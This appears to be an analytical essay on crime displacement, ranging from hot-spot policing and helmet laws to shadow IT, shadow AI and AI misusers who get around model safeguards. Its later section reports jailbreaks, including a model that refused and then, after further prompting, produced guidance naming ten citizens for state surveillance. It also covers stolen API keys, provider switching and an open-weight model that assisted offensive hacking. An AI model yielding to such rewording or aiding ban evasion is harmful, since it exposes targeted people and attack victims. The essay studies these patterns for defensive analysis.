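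Two other reviews found diffusion more likely than displacement. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered 44 studies, and *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) covered programmes that tackle the causes of crime at particular places. But the reviews share some authors and draw on overlapping research, so their findings are not fully independent.

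Together they make it very unlikely that displacement is usually complete. If it were, crime around the hot spots should have risen in most of the tests. The evidence that crime nearby usually falls is weaker.

### Why crime can fall nearby

Offenders may overestimate how far a crackdown reaches, like the children who didn't know which buses had cameras. They may also find nearby streets unsuitable. A drug market, for example, needs passing customers and somewhere to hide the drugs, and a corner two blocks away may have neither.

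Researchers in Jersey City looked directly for offenders who had moved. Police targeted one site for prostitution and one for drug dealing, and observers counted activity there and in the surrounding blocks. Activity fell by 45% at the prostitution site and 58% at the drug site. It also fell in the surrounding blocks. Braga and colleagues report that fieldwork and interviews with arrested offenders confirmed that they hadn't moved nearby. This is better evidence than police counts alone, though it comes from only two sites.

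Arrests can reduce crime without displacing it, because someone in jail can't offend on the targeted street or a nearby one. In one arm of a Philadelphia trial, police concentrated on repeat offenders in violent hot spots. Violent crime fell by 42% in those hot spots and also fell within two blocks of them.

Some apparent diffusion may just be the effect of officers patrolling outside their assigned hot spots. In a trial in Peterborough, England, officers found it hard to stay inside the boundaries of their hot spots, and crime also fell within 50 metres of those boundaries. If officers were patrolling there, ordinary deterrence could explain the fall.

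### Motorcycle thieves without helmets

West Germany required riders of faster motorcycles to wear helmets from 1976 and extended the rule to many slower ones in 1978, but there was no penalty for ignoring it until August 1980, when police began issuing on-the-spot fines. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that the rule had no effect on theft until the fines began. Thefts then fell every year, because anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse would have to ride it away without a helmet and risk being stopped.

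These are the police figures for selected years, as given in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*:

| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 72,170 | 376,946 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

In 1986 there were about 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts than in 1980, a fall of 65%, and only about 6,000 more car thefts. Even if the fines caused all the extra car thefts, the displacement rate into cars would be 6%. Car theft had risen by a similar amount in the seven years before the fines, so the rate may have been zero.

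The figures after 1983 suggest that motorcycle thieves were not switching to cars. By 1983, motorcycle thefts had fallen by about 35,000 and car thefts had risen by 18,000, so an evaluation that ended then would have found an apparent displacement rate of about one half. Over the next three years, motorcycle thefts fell by another 64,000 and car thefts fell too, although car thefts should have risen most in that period if thieves had been switching.

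The figures for bicycle theft are harder to interpret. Thefts rose by about 95,000 between 1980 and 1982, far more than motorcycle thefts fell over the same period, so displacement can't explain most of the rise. Thefts then fell, but around 1983 household insurance stopped covering bicycles, which gave victims less reason to report a theft. Better locks may also have reduced thefts.

Mayhew and colleagues considered whether motorcycle theft fell because the number of young people was declining, but other kinds of theft, which young people also commit, rose by 21%. Similar falls followed helmet laws elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts dropped by 24% in the year after the law took effect in 1973. Dutch surveys found that the share of people reporting a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% to 6.4% in a year.

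Professional thieves could buy a helmet, so the helmet law mainly stopped people who stole motorcycles for a thrill or a ride home late at night. The size of the fall in thefts suggests that they had committed most of them. A car was a poor substitute because it was usually better secured and took more skill to steal and drive. They could have robbed someone for the taxi fare instead, but that meant confronting a victim and risking a much heavier sentence.

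### A trial across Bogotá

In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá reorganised policing, relying on the consensus that crackdowns on hot spots don't move crime elsewhere. The city ran the changes as an experiment with researchers. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that they brought no meaningful or statistically significant fall in crime. Crime on the targeted streets may have fallen modestly, but some crime, especially property crime, seems to have moved nearby. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019).

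The researchers and police chose 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with crime problems. They randomly assigned 756 of them to extra patrols for eight months, which raised patrol time from 92 to 169 minutes a day. They also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 of these got extra patrols too. The city hired no new officers, so patrols took the extra time from the other streets in their area, which lost only about a minute a day each.

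To look for displacement, the researchers compared streets within 250 metres of a targeted segment with streets further away. Their estimates for the whole eight months were:

| | Change in reported crimes |
|---|---|
| Targeted streets | −101 |
| Streets within 250 metres | +914 |
| Total | +813 |
| Property crimes in the total | +990 |
| Violent crimes in the total | −177 |

An increase of 813 crimes is about 2% of the city's reported crime, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 914 to a rise of 1,926. Dividing the estimated 914 extra crimes on nearby streets by the 101 prevented on targeted streets would imply that each crime prevented displaced nine others, which is implausible. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 101 is too close to zero to give a reliable ratio. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, treats the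 weak effect on Bogotá's targeted streets as the surprising result. If crime barely fell on those streets, there was little crime to displace from them.

Property and violent crime seem to have responded differently. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but a difference this large between them would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who wants money will look for another victim, while someone who avoids a fight because a patrol is passing may have calmed down an hour later. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights.

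### What a large trial can detect

Crime near the extra patrols in Bogotá rose by an estimated 0.017 crimes per street, or one extra crime for every 60 streets over eight months. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. If a trial of that size measured 50 streets around each of 30 hot spots, with Bogotá's average crime rate, the effect would be about 25 extra crimes among roughly 450, when chance alone would typically change the count by about 21. Across the roughly 52,000 streets near Bogotá's extra patrols, the same small effect would add almost 900 crimes.

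The trial also measured crime further from each hot spot than most other trials did, and it did so while the patrols were still under way. Some earlier studies checked for displacement only after the crackdown had ended.

*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) points out, however, that the hot spots were so close together that treating one street could affect many others. A street in the crowded city centre was almost certain to be near a targeted segment whichever segments were drawn in the lottery, while a street in a quiet suburb might never be. The data therefore behaved more like dozens of clusters than thousands of separate streets. Blattman and colleagues allowed for this by rerunning the lottery many times on a computer to see how large an effect chance could produce. After these corrections, an effect as large as the one around the extra patrols would arise by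 chance about 11% of the time. The displacement would otherwise have looked larger and highly significant.

The result also depends on how displacement is modelled. When the researchers counted the targeted streets nearby, instead of asking only whether there were any, the estimated effect of extra patrols on neighbouring streets became slightly adverse. This is suggestive evidence of displacement and fairly good evidence against a large overall benefit. The published article rules out a total fall in crime of more than 2%.

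The trial also weakens the case for diffusion in the earlier reviews. Blattman and colleagues point out that 8 of the 13 estimates for nearby areas in an earlier review by Braga's group had p-values below 0.001, although the studies were much smaller than the Bogotá trial. They suspect many of those studies ignored clustering and so overstated their precision.

Braga and colleagues argue that targeted and comparison streets in Bogotá were often next to each other, so the patrols probably affected both. Using comparison streets more than 250 metres away should solve much of this problem, though it wouldn't catch offenders who travelled across the city. Braga and colleagues also object that the version of the trial they assessed mixed robbery, a violent crime, with property crime. That matters to anyone worried about getting hurt, but it weakens the explanation based on motive less, because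 robbers also want money.

### Trackers that thieves could and couldn't see

Lojack is a radio device hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, it starts sending a signal that the police can follow. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that Lojack's introduction was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state.

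Even a few hidden trackers can deter people who steal many cars. If 2% of cars have one, someone who steals a single car has a 2% chance of taking a tracked one, but someone who steals 50 a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one. Since thieves can't tell which cars have trackers, they can reduce the risk only by stealing fewer cars or going somewhere without the system.

A driver who buys a hidden tracker makes everyone's car safer, but their own car is no less likely to be stolen than the one next to it. Buyers therefore get only a small part of the benefit, and too few people will buy trackers unless insurers or governments help pay for them.

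Ford introduced the same device in Mexico in a way that let thieves avoid it. From 2001 it installed the device in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurance records to find that theft risk fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the system, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, a displacement rate of about 18%.

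Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear rise in thefts of other models. This suggests that many thieves were stealing cars to sell for parts, which have to fit a particular model, since a thief who wanted a getaway car could have taken any make. But if the other 97 thefts a year had spread across every other model in Mexico, the rise would have been very hard to detect, so 18% may be too low. Other changes at the time could also have affected the result, because the study relies on comparing thefts before and after the trackers arrived.

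The two countries differ in many ways besides the advertising, but the contrast is what we would expect if visible protection helps thieves choose a target. Even with a public list of protected models, though, displacement was incomplete, and most of the reduction in theft seems to have lasted.

### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version harder to misuse. US deaths involving heroin then rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), by the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, estimates that the change led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented.

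Heroin use was already growing for other reasons, so the change can't account for every additional death. But heroin deaths began to climb the month after the new version appeared, and they grew more where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. This is the best evidence that the change contributed.

The displacement rate was therefore about 1 when measured in deaths, but probably lower when measured in people, because some users must have stopped or stayed with prescription drugs. If so, heroin was deadlier than the OxyContin misuse it replaced, and this was malign displacement.

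### Motive, substitutes and visibility

Crime moves more readily when the offender's motive lasts. Braga and colleagues report an example from an operation in Newark, New Jersey. Assaults and shootings also fell in the surrounding block and at hours when the operation wasn't running, but robbery seems to have moved to that block and those hours. The motive for drug trafficking is very durable, and Blattman and colleagues cite research from Mexico in which enforcement pushed trafficking into neighbouring municipalities.

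They also cite a trial of drink-driving checkpoints in India, where drunk drivers, who still had to get home, took other routes. But Braga and colleagues report that night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% in the same programme, so the detours didn't cancel the benefit.

An offender's motive doesn't always predict whether crime will be displaced. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a trial in Medellín, Colombia, that raised patrols at 384 of 967 hot spots from about an hour to at least 105 minutes a day. According to Blattman and colleagues, car thefts fell both in the hot spots and nearby, even though car thieves often steal for money. In Mesa, Arizona, extra patrols with licence plate readers seem to have displaced disorder and crimes against people, which one might expect to be impulsive.

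A lasting motive leads to displacement only if there is a close enough substitute. Someone dependent on opioids could switch to heroin, despite its dangers, while a teenager who wanted to ride a motorcycle had nothing very similar to switch to. Displacement also depends on how much a rule covers. Germany's helmet law applied to nearly all motorcycles, whereas England's steering locks protected only new cars, which left thieves plenty of older ones that they already knew how to steal.

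Police can't do much about motives, but they can often choose how visible their enforcement is. Hidden enforcement works only if offenders know it exists and can't tell where it is. A patrol has to be visible to deter anyone, but a robber who sees one can walk to the next street. Police can make moving elsewhere riskier by varying where and when they patrol, so that offenders can't assume a street is safe because they see no police there.

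## Staff who leave approved systems

Many employees who break their employer's IT rules are only trying to do their jobs. If an email filter blocks a customer's file, a clerk may ask the customer to send it to a private account. Getting past a rule that obstructs legitimate work is called a workaround. Workarounds are likely to be common, because employees still have to finish the work that the rule obstructs.

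Shadow IT is the software, devices and accounts that staff use for work without their employer's approval. Slides published by SoS-VO (2016), a network for research on computer security, describe staff who sent work documents to their home email, used Dropbox instead of the official file-sharing system, or turned documents into images to get them out. Some government employees worked from Starbucks, presumably because its network had fewer restrictions. According to the slides, tighter rules push people towards shadow IT when the rules don't fit their work.

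Most research suggests that staff leave approved systems because security rules get in the way of their work. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that this conflict was the main reason for breaking the rules. A 2014 study of health care, summarised in CPS-VO's *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (2014), called circumvention "the norm" in its title.

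### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens of compliance against its benefits, both for themselves and for their employer. The researchers propose that each person has a limited willingness to put up with security demands, that every demand uses some of it, and that people comply less once they reach a threshold.

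Suppose an employee will spend up to 20 minutes a day on security. Logging in takes 9 minutes and encrypting files takes 8, so the employee does both. The company then introduces a check that takes 6 minutes and monitors it closely. All three would take 23 minutes, so the employee does the new check and stops encrypting files. The company sees full compliance with its new rule and may not notice that files are no longer being encrypted.

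In the earlier model of channels A and B, actors compared different ways of doing one thing. A budget links otherwise unrelated rules, so a new rule can lead people to break one they used to follow. An employer should therefore count the time its existing rules take before adding another.

Seventeen interviews can show how employees explain their decisions, but not whether all the rules draw on one limited budget of patience. Employees might instead judge each rule separately and ignore the ones that take too long. A company could test this by giving a new security task to randomly chosen staff and checking whether they became less careful about older, unrelated rules.

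### Shadow security

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at one multinational company. The interviews lasted about 50 minutes each and covered American and British staff up to lower-middle management. Interviewers asked staff about their experience of security policies, and many described workarounds without being pressed to confess to anything.

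| Problem with the approved system | Workaround | People who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable remote connection | Keeping working files on a laptop | 12 |
| Long wait for access | Using a colleague's login | 13 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Writing them down | 37 |
| Security blocked the main task | Other unapproved practices, such as having a sender disguise a file's type | 43 |

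One employee described a new team member who used other people's logins until he got his own access to the systems about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

Security had blocked the main task of 53 people, by their own account. If the 43 in the last row were all among them, about four in five of those blocked found a way around it at least once. This figure counts people rather than tasks, so it isn't a displacement rate. Someone who got around one block may have accepted many others. The participants were volunteers who answered a company newsletter and received about $40. People with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer, although some participants may not have reported their workarounds.

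Of these 118 employees, 108 said they actively protected the information they handled. When the official method was too slow, they improvised their own protections, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. One employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted the copy.

Such protections cover only the risks that employees understand. Software can often recover a deleted file from a memory stick, and when colleagues share a login, the records attribute actions to the wrong person. This displacement can be what criminologists call malign, because the work continues with weaker protection than before.

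Team managers often tolerated the workarounds because they too were under pressure to get work done. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Eight people said the company seemed to ignore security concerns they reported.

Stricter enforcement may still work. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that rigid technical controls can prevent workarounds, though they cause resentment. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of earlier research, reports evidence suggesting that employees stop a forbidden action when the punishment is severe. But an employee who stops using memory sticks for fear of punishment may start emailing files home instead.

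### Bankers' private messages

The largest crackdown on unapproved workplace channels concerned bankers' messages. American brokers must keep communications about their "business as such". The record-keeping rule has used this phrase since 1961, but Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that regulators have never defined it. A message to a client about a trade clearly counts, while one about where to meet for lunch may not.

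JPMorgan's fines in December 2021 came to $200 million, $125 million from the SEC and the rest from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. In 2022, according to Finance Magnates, 16 Wall Street firms paid $1.1 billion. More than 70 firms agreed to pay over half a billion dollars in 2024, Briz, Magee and Kernisky (2024) report in *A Long Winter's Nap?*

The SEC says it brought 95 of these cases from fiscal year 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per case. Finance Magnates reports that the SEC's and CFTC's combined penalties were over $2 billion. The SEC's figure appears to cover only its own fines, in which case the combined total must be above $2.3 billion.

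The campaign wound down when the administration changed. In January 2025 the SEC announced settlements with 12 firms, and White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* described these as possibly the last. In an April 2026 statement, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC's new leadership called the cases a misuse of resources that identified no direct harm to investors. None of the five developments in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) concerned private messages.

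Firms must still keep records. The SEC refused requests from several firms to soften their earlier settlements, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has also kept its focus, according to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026).

The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that the private messages were harmless. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that regulators argue such messages are often impossible to recover. If a banker had used WhatsApp to cheat a client, the best evidence would probably have been in the messages the bank failed to keep. Still, the new leadership may be right that most of the messages were routine and that investigators could have achieved more by pursuing fraud directly.

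### Where the messages went

Bankers who stopped texting clients on private apps could have returned to the firm's recorded systems, switched to harder-to-trace channels such as disappearing messages, or phoned clients instead. The public evidence doesn't show how many did each.

Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign strengthened firms' efforts to keep records. But neither those efforts nor the number of fines measures how many messages staff sent outside approved systems. Fines would have fallen after January 2025 whatever bankers were doing, because the SEC had stopped looking for these cases.

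How firms responded also matters, because the fines fell mainly on them, while staff chose which app to use. Maurin (2023), in *Clients versus compliance*, reports that most banks banned private messaging outright, while some looked for technology to monitor it. A ban doesn't stop clients who prefer WhatsApp from using it, and a banker who receives a message there has to ignore it, persuade the client to switch or break the rule.

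The SEC's rule doesn't generally require brokers to record phone calls, so a banker who calls instead of texting is obeying it. The switch still counts as displacement under the channel-based definition if the rule caused it. It may also leave an investigator with less evidence than before, since a private phone might have kept the texts.

Firms could learn more from data they already have. If messages returned to recorded systems after a ban, traffic there should have risen most among staff who deal with clients. If staff started talking instead, company phone records should show more or longer calls. Neither method would detect disappearing messages on a private phone, but if recorded traffic and calls both stayed flat, a firm would have good reason to suspect that staff were sending them.

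The present rule may discourage firms from searching for missing messages, because a search may turn up proof of their own violation. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the industry's trade body, SIFMA, wants a safe harbour under which failing to keep one particular item wouldn't by itself suggest that a firm's whole system was unreasonable. This would make honest audits less risky, but it could also let a firm with a respectable written policy tolerate a great deal of private messaging.

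The changes on the SEC's agenda for October 2026 included one that would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). If that change narrows the duty, violations will fall even if bankers keep sending the same messages.

### Unapproved AI tools

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. The best international evidence on it is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. AI use has grown since, so the levels of use it reports are probably out of date.

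In the survey, 58% of employees said they used AI at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) also reports that 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it.

These figures don't prove that bans drive AI use underground. Only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, and some of those policies must have allowed it. Employees whose workplace had no ban can't have moved to private chatbots because of one. Many of the policies that employees broke may have been general ones, such as rules about confidential data.

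A survey taken after a ban can't separate the two kinds of use either. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 employees use public chatbots on work computers and another 10 use them only on their own phones. The firm bans chatbots and blocks them on its network. Afterwards 5 people still use them on work computers and 25 use them on phones, so a survey answered honestly would count 30 people breaking the ban. The number on work computers fell by 35 and the number on phones rose by 15, a displacement rate of 43%. The other 15 people breaking the ban were using chatbots the same way before it.

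Phone use may have been growing anyway, so the firm would also need a measure of total use and a comparison group, such as offices where the ban started later.

Official surveys haven't filled the gap. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey included a question on whether people used AI at work, with ChatGPT among the examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) quotes the question, which doesn't cover who provided the tool or whether the employer approved it. Technology companies publish more detailed figures, but many of them sell AI tools or software to detect them.

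Sometimes the order of events shows that a ban can't have started the behaviour. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The ban may later have pushed some chatbot use onto private devices.

People seem to use unapproved AI mostly for ordinary work. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists drafting and summarising documents, reviewing code, analysing data and preparing presentations, though it relies on industry surveys. It also notes that approved software may contain AI features the employer never considered, so an employee could use shadow AI without leaving an approved program.

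### Whether a better tool brings people back

The usual advice is to give staff an approved tool good enough that they don't want another. This follows from research on workarounds. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 19 people said they had behaved securely because it took little effort or because some other change led to it. One worked in a building about to introduce shared desks, which would stop people leaving papers out overnight.

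There is little direct evidence that providing an approved tool draws people back. The Melbourne survey suggests that approved tools often don't fully replace the alternatives. If the 70% who used free public tools and the 42% who used their employer's are shares of the same group, at least 12% used both, or at least 29% of those who used an employer's tool. Some may have had permission to use both, and a single survey can't show whether people used public tools less after getting an approved one. A fair test would give the tool to randomly chosen teams first and measure how much the other teams kept using public ones.

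Delays can also lead staff to leave approved systems. Of the 118 interviewees, 38 said slow IT support or slow access set-up had forced them to find their own solutions. If a company takes a year to approve an AI model, staff may prefer a newer one by then.

A more basic limit of better tools is that they may not bring back people who left a system because it records them. Suppose that sending a message takes a banker 6 units of effort on the firm's recorded system and 2 on WhatsApp. A redesign that cuts the 6 to 1 should bring back anyone who only wanted convenience. But a banker who is leaking information also faces an expected penalty on the recorded system, equivalent to, say, 20 units of effort. The total there is still 21 after the redesign, so the leaker stays on WhatsApp.

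The redesign could still make the leaker easier to find. Kirlappos and colleagues note that widespread rule-breaking creates noise that hides signs of an attack. In the earlier example of a bank's phone audit, about 200 of 1,000 staff used private phones for business. Suppose 10 of them were hiding misconduct. If a better system brought back 180 of the other 190, only 20 would remain, and half of them would be hiding misconduct, compared with one in twenty before. It would also be much more practical to investigate 20 people than 200.

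Employees can want to hide their AI use without having done anything wrong. A 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some may fear that their manager will think less of their work or decide that the company could manage without them. An approved chatbot that logs every question could add to that fear. A promise to use the logs only to investigate security incidents, and never to judge performance, might reassure these employees if they believed it. It would not draw someone who was stealing data to the approved chatbot, because the logs would reveal the theft.

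## Misusers of AI models who change method, provider or model

Developers that run AI models try to stop people from using them to hack into companies or pose as hundreds of voters. The model may refuse the request, or the developer may close the account. The person can then reword the request, get access through another account or provider, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's monitoring because its parameters are public.

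The developer can observe much more in some of these cases than in others:

| What the person does next | What the original developer can see | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | Every attempt, if it recognises them | – |
| Opens a new account | The requests, but not who is behind them | – |
| Uses a stolen account | The requests, under the owner's name | The owner, who gets the bill |
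| Goes to another provider | Nothing | The other provider |
| Runs an open-weight model | Nothing | The victims |

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people who would otherwise have got harmful help. Of these, 700 give up, 100 succeed by rewording the request, 120 go to another provider and 80 switch to an open-weight model. The displacement rate is 22%, because 200 of the 900 people who stopped getting help from the model went elsewhere. The developer sees only that those 900 stopped getting help from its model, not how many of them went elsewhere.

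### Rewording the request

A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that a model's safeguards should refuse. People typically disguise the purpose of the request or ask only for the parts that look harmless. Jailbreaking is more like the disguises of Amsterdam's drug dealers than a move to another street, because every attempt still passes through the developer's systems.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user linked to China's security services asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to intercept, question or watch. In another, a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces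 would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to citing anonymous sources. It is unclear how much safer this left the people the propagandist had wanted to name.

A developer could measure this kind of displacement fairly well, since the refused request and the later ones are in the same logs. It could, for example, count how often someone gets the same help within a day of a refusal. Anthropic's report describes cases that the company chose because they were notable, so it doesn't show how often rewording works.

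### New accounts and stolen ones

One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Anthropic banned the accounts and expects the operator to try again with new ones, so it built detection around the operator's behaviour instead of the accounts.

Such cases make ban counts hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If everyone had used as many accounts as the Bangladeshi operator, these would have belonged to about 29 people. A rise in bans could mean more misusers, better detection or the same people returning more often.

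Other misusers steal access. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic could still see the hacktivist's requests, but they appeared to come from legitimate customers.

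A stolen key provides free computing and hides the thief's identity, so people may steal keys even when a developer hasn't banned them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI company's systems and immediately switched from their own keys to the victim's. The criminal still had their own access, so a ban can't explain the switch.

The cause is clearer for three Iranian propaganda operations. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the operators registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. They would have had little need for foreign numbers without the block.

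### Using several providers

The best candidate for a case of misusers moving between providers comes from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, apparently by people it had acted against before. Anthropic investigated and found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets made to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans.

This shows that bans at one provider don't necessarily end an operation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's enforcement caused the operator to move to Claude. Anthropic doesn't report when the operator began using each service, so the operator may have used both all along.

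People also combine providers because the models do different things. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 descriptions of images. Claude couldn't generate images, so the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model.

A misuser can also choose a less protected model from the same developer. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have deterred attackers or led them to use the other models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The absence of known cases is encouraging, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

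Providers could estimate how much bans displace misuse by checking whether each banned operation's behaviour appeared elsewhere in the month after the ban, and comparing this with similar operations that nobody had banned yet. If 30% of the banned operations appeared at a new provider, against 20% of the others, the bans would account for about 10 percentage points of the movement. A provider can't do this alone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models.

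### Moving to open-weight models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software, which was designed for testing an organisation's own defences, runs AI agents that search for weaknesses and exploit them.

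The NCSC's account shows that attackers now have channels outside developers' control, but the NCSC doesn't attribute the rise to bans or refusals. Cheaper open models could have drawn in new attackers even without any enforcement. Some attackers would probably have used a leading closed model if its developer had allowed it. Those attackers count as displaced, but nobody knows how many there are.

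Resold access is equally ambiguous, because a buyer may have lost their own account, live in a blocked country or want a discount. Buyers also may not get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Some projects use local models from the start. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but left the system running.

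An open-weight model's appeal to attackers depends on what they give up by using it. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast, while the two best closed models in earlier tests did so in six and seven out of ten.

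K3 was therefore a poorer substitute, but its safeguards were also much weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive hacking without resistance. An attacker whom the better models consistently refuse might reasonably prefer K3.

Victims can see attacks that use open-weight models on private hardware, even though developers can't monitor that use. The NCSC found that the new hacking tools generated a lot of network activity and were easy to detect, although it warned that later versions might be stealthier. Counts based on what victims see cover attacks made with any model, so they are a better guide to total activity than any developer's list of bans.

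### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Bans on online communities provide better evidence on displacement, because researchers can often read what people post before and after a ban. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and the racist r/CoonTown. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the effect in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), using more than 100 million posts and comments. They identified hateful terms typical of the two forums and compared the forums' members with similar Reddit users.

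More members stopped using Reddit than expected from the comparison. Those who stayed reduced their use of the hateful terms by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech in those forums didn't rise significantly, so little of it was displaced within Reddit.

The study couldn't measure what members posted elsewhere after leaving Reddit. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021). They followed two other communities that Reddit had restricted or banned: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both set up their own websites.

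Each community had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, so the displacement rate by volume was below one. But members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation on the new site, which may have offset part of the benefit of lower volume. The study found no comparable overall change for r/Incels.

The r/The_Donald and r/Incels communities rebuilt themselves on new sites, so data from them may overstate how much activity typically survives a ban. A community that fell apart after its ban would have had no new site to study. But some members may have moved to places the researchers didn't cover.

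AI misuse may be easier to displace than an online community. A ban damages a forum by scattering the members who give it value, and a new site has to attract them again. By contrast, a hacker who switches models needs only the new model. The Reddit studies are good evidence that bans can reduce overall activity, but their displacement rates probably don't apply to hackers.

### Refusing a request or removing a skill

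A refusal leaves the model's skill intact, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use all of it. This is a particular problem for open-weight models because, as Forkast notes, users can quickly remove the safeguards. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the skill, so that rewording a request doesn't help.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking as its training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in later reinforcement learning. It removed both from the released version's training and kept the general programming tasks.

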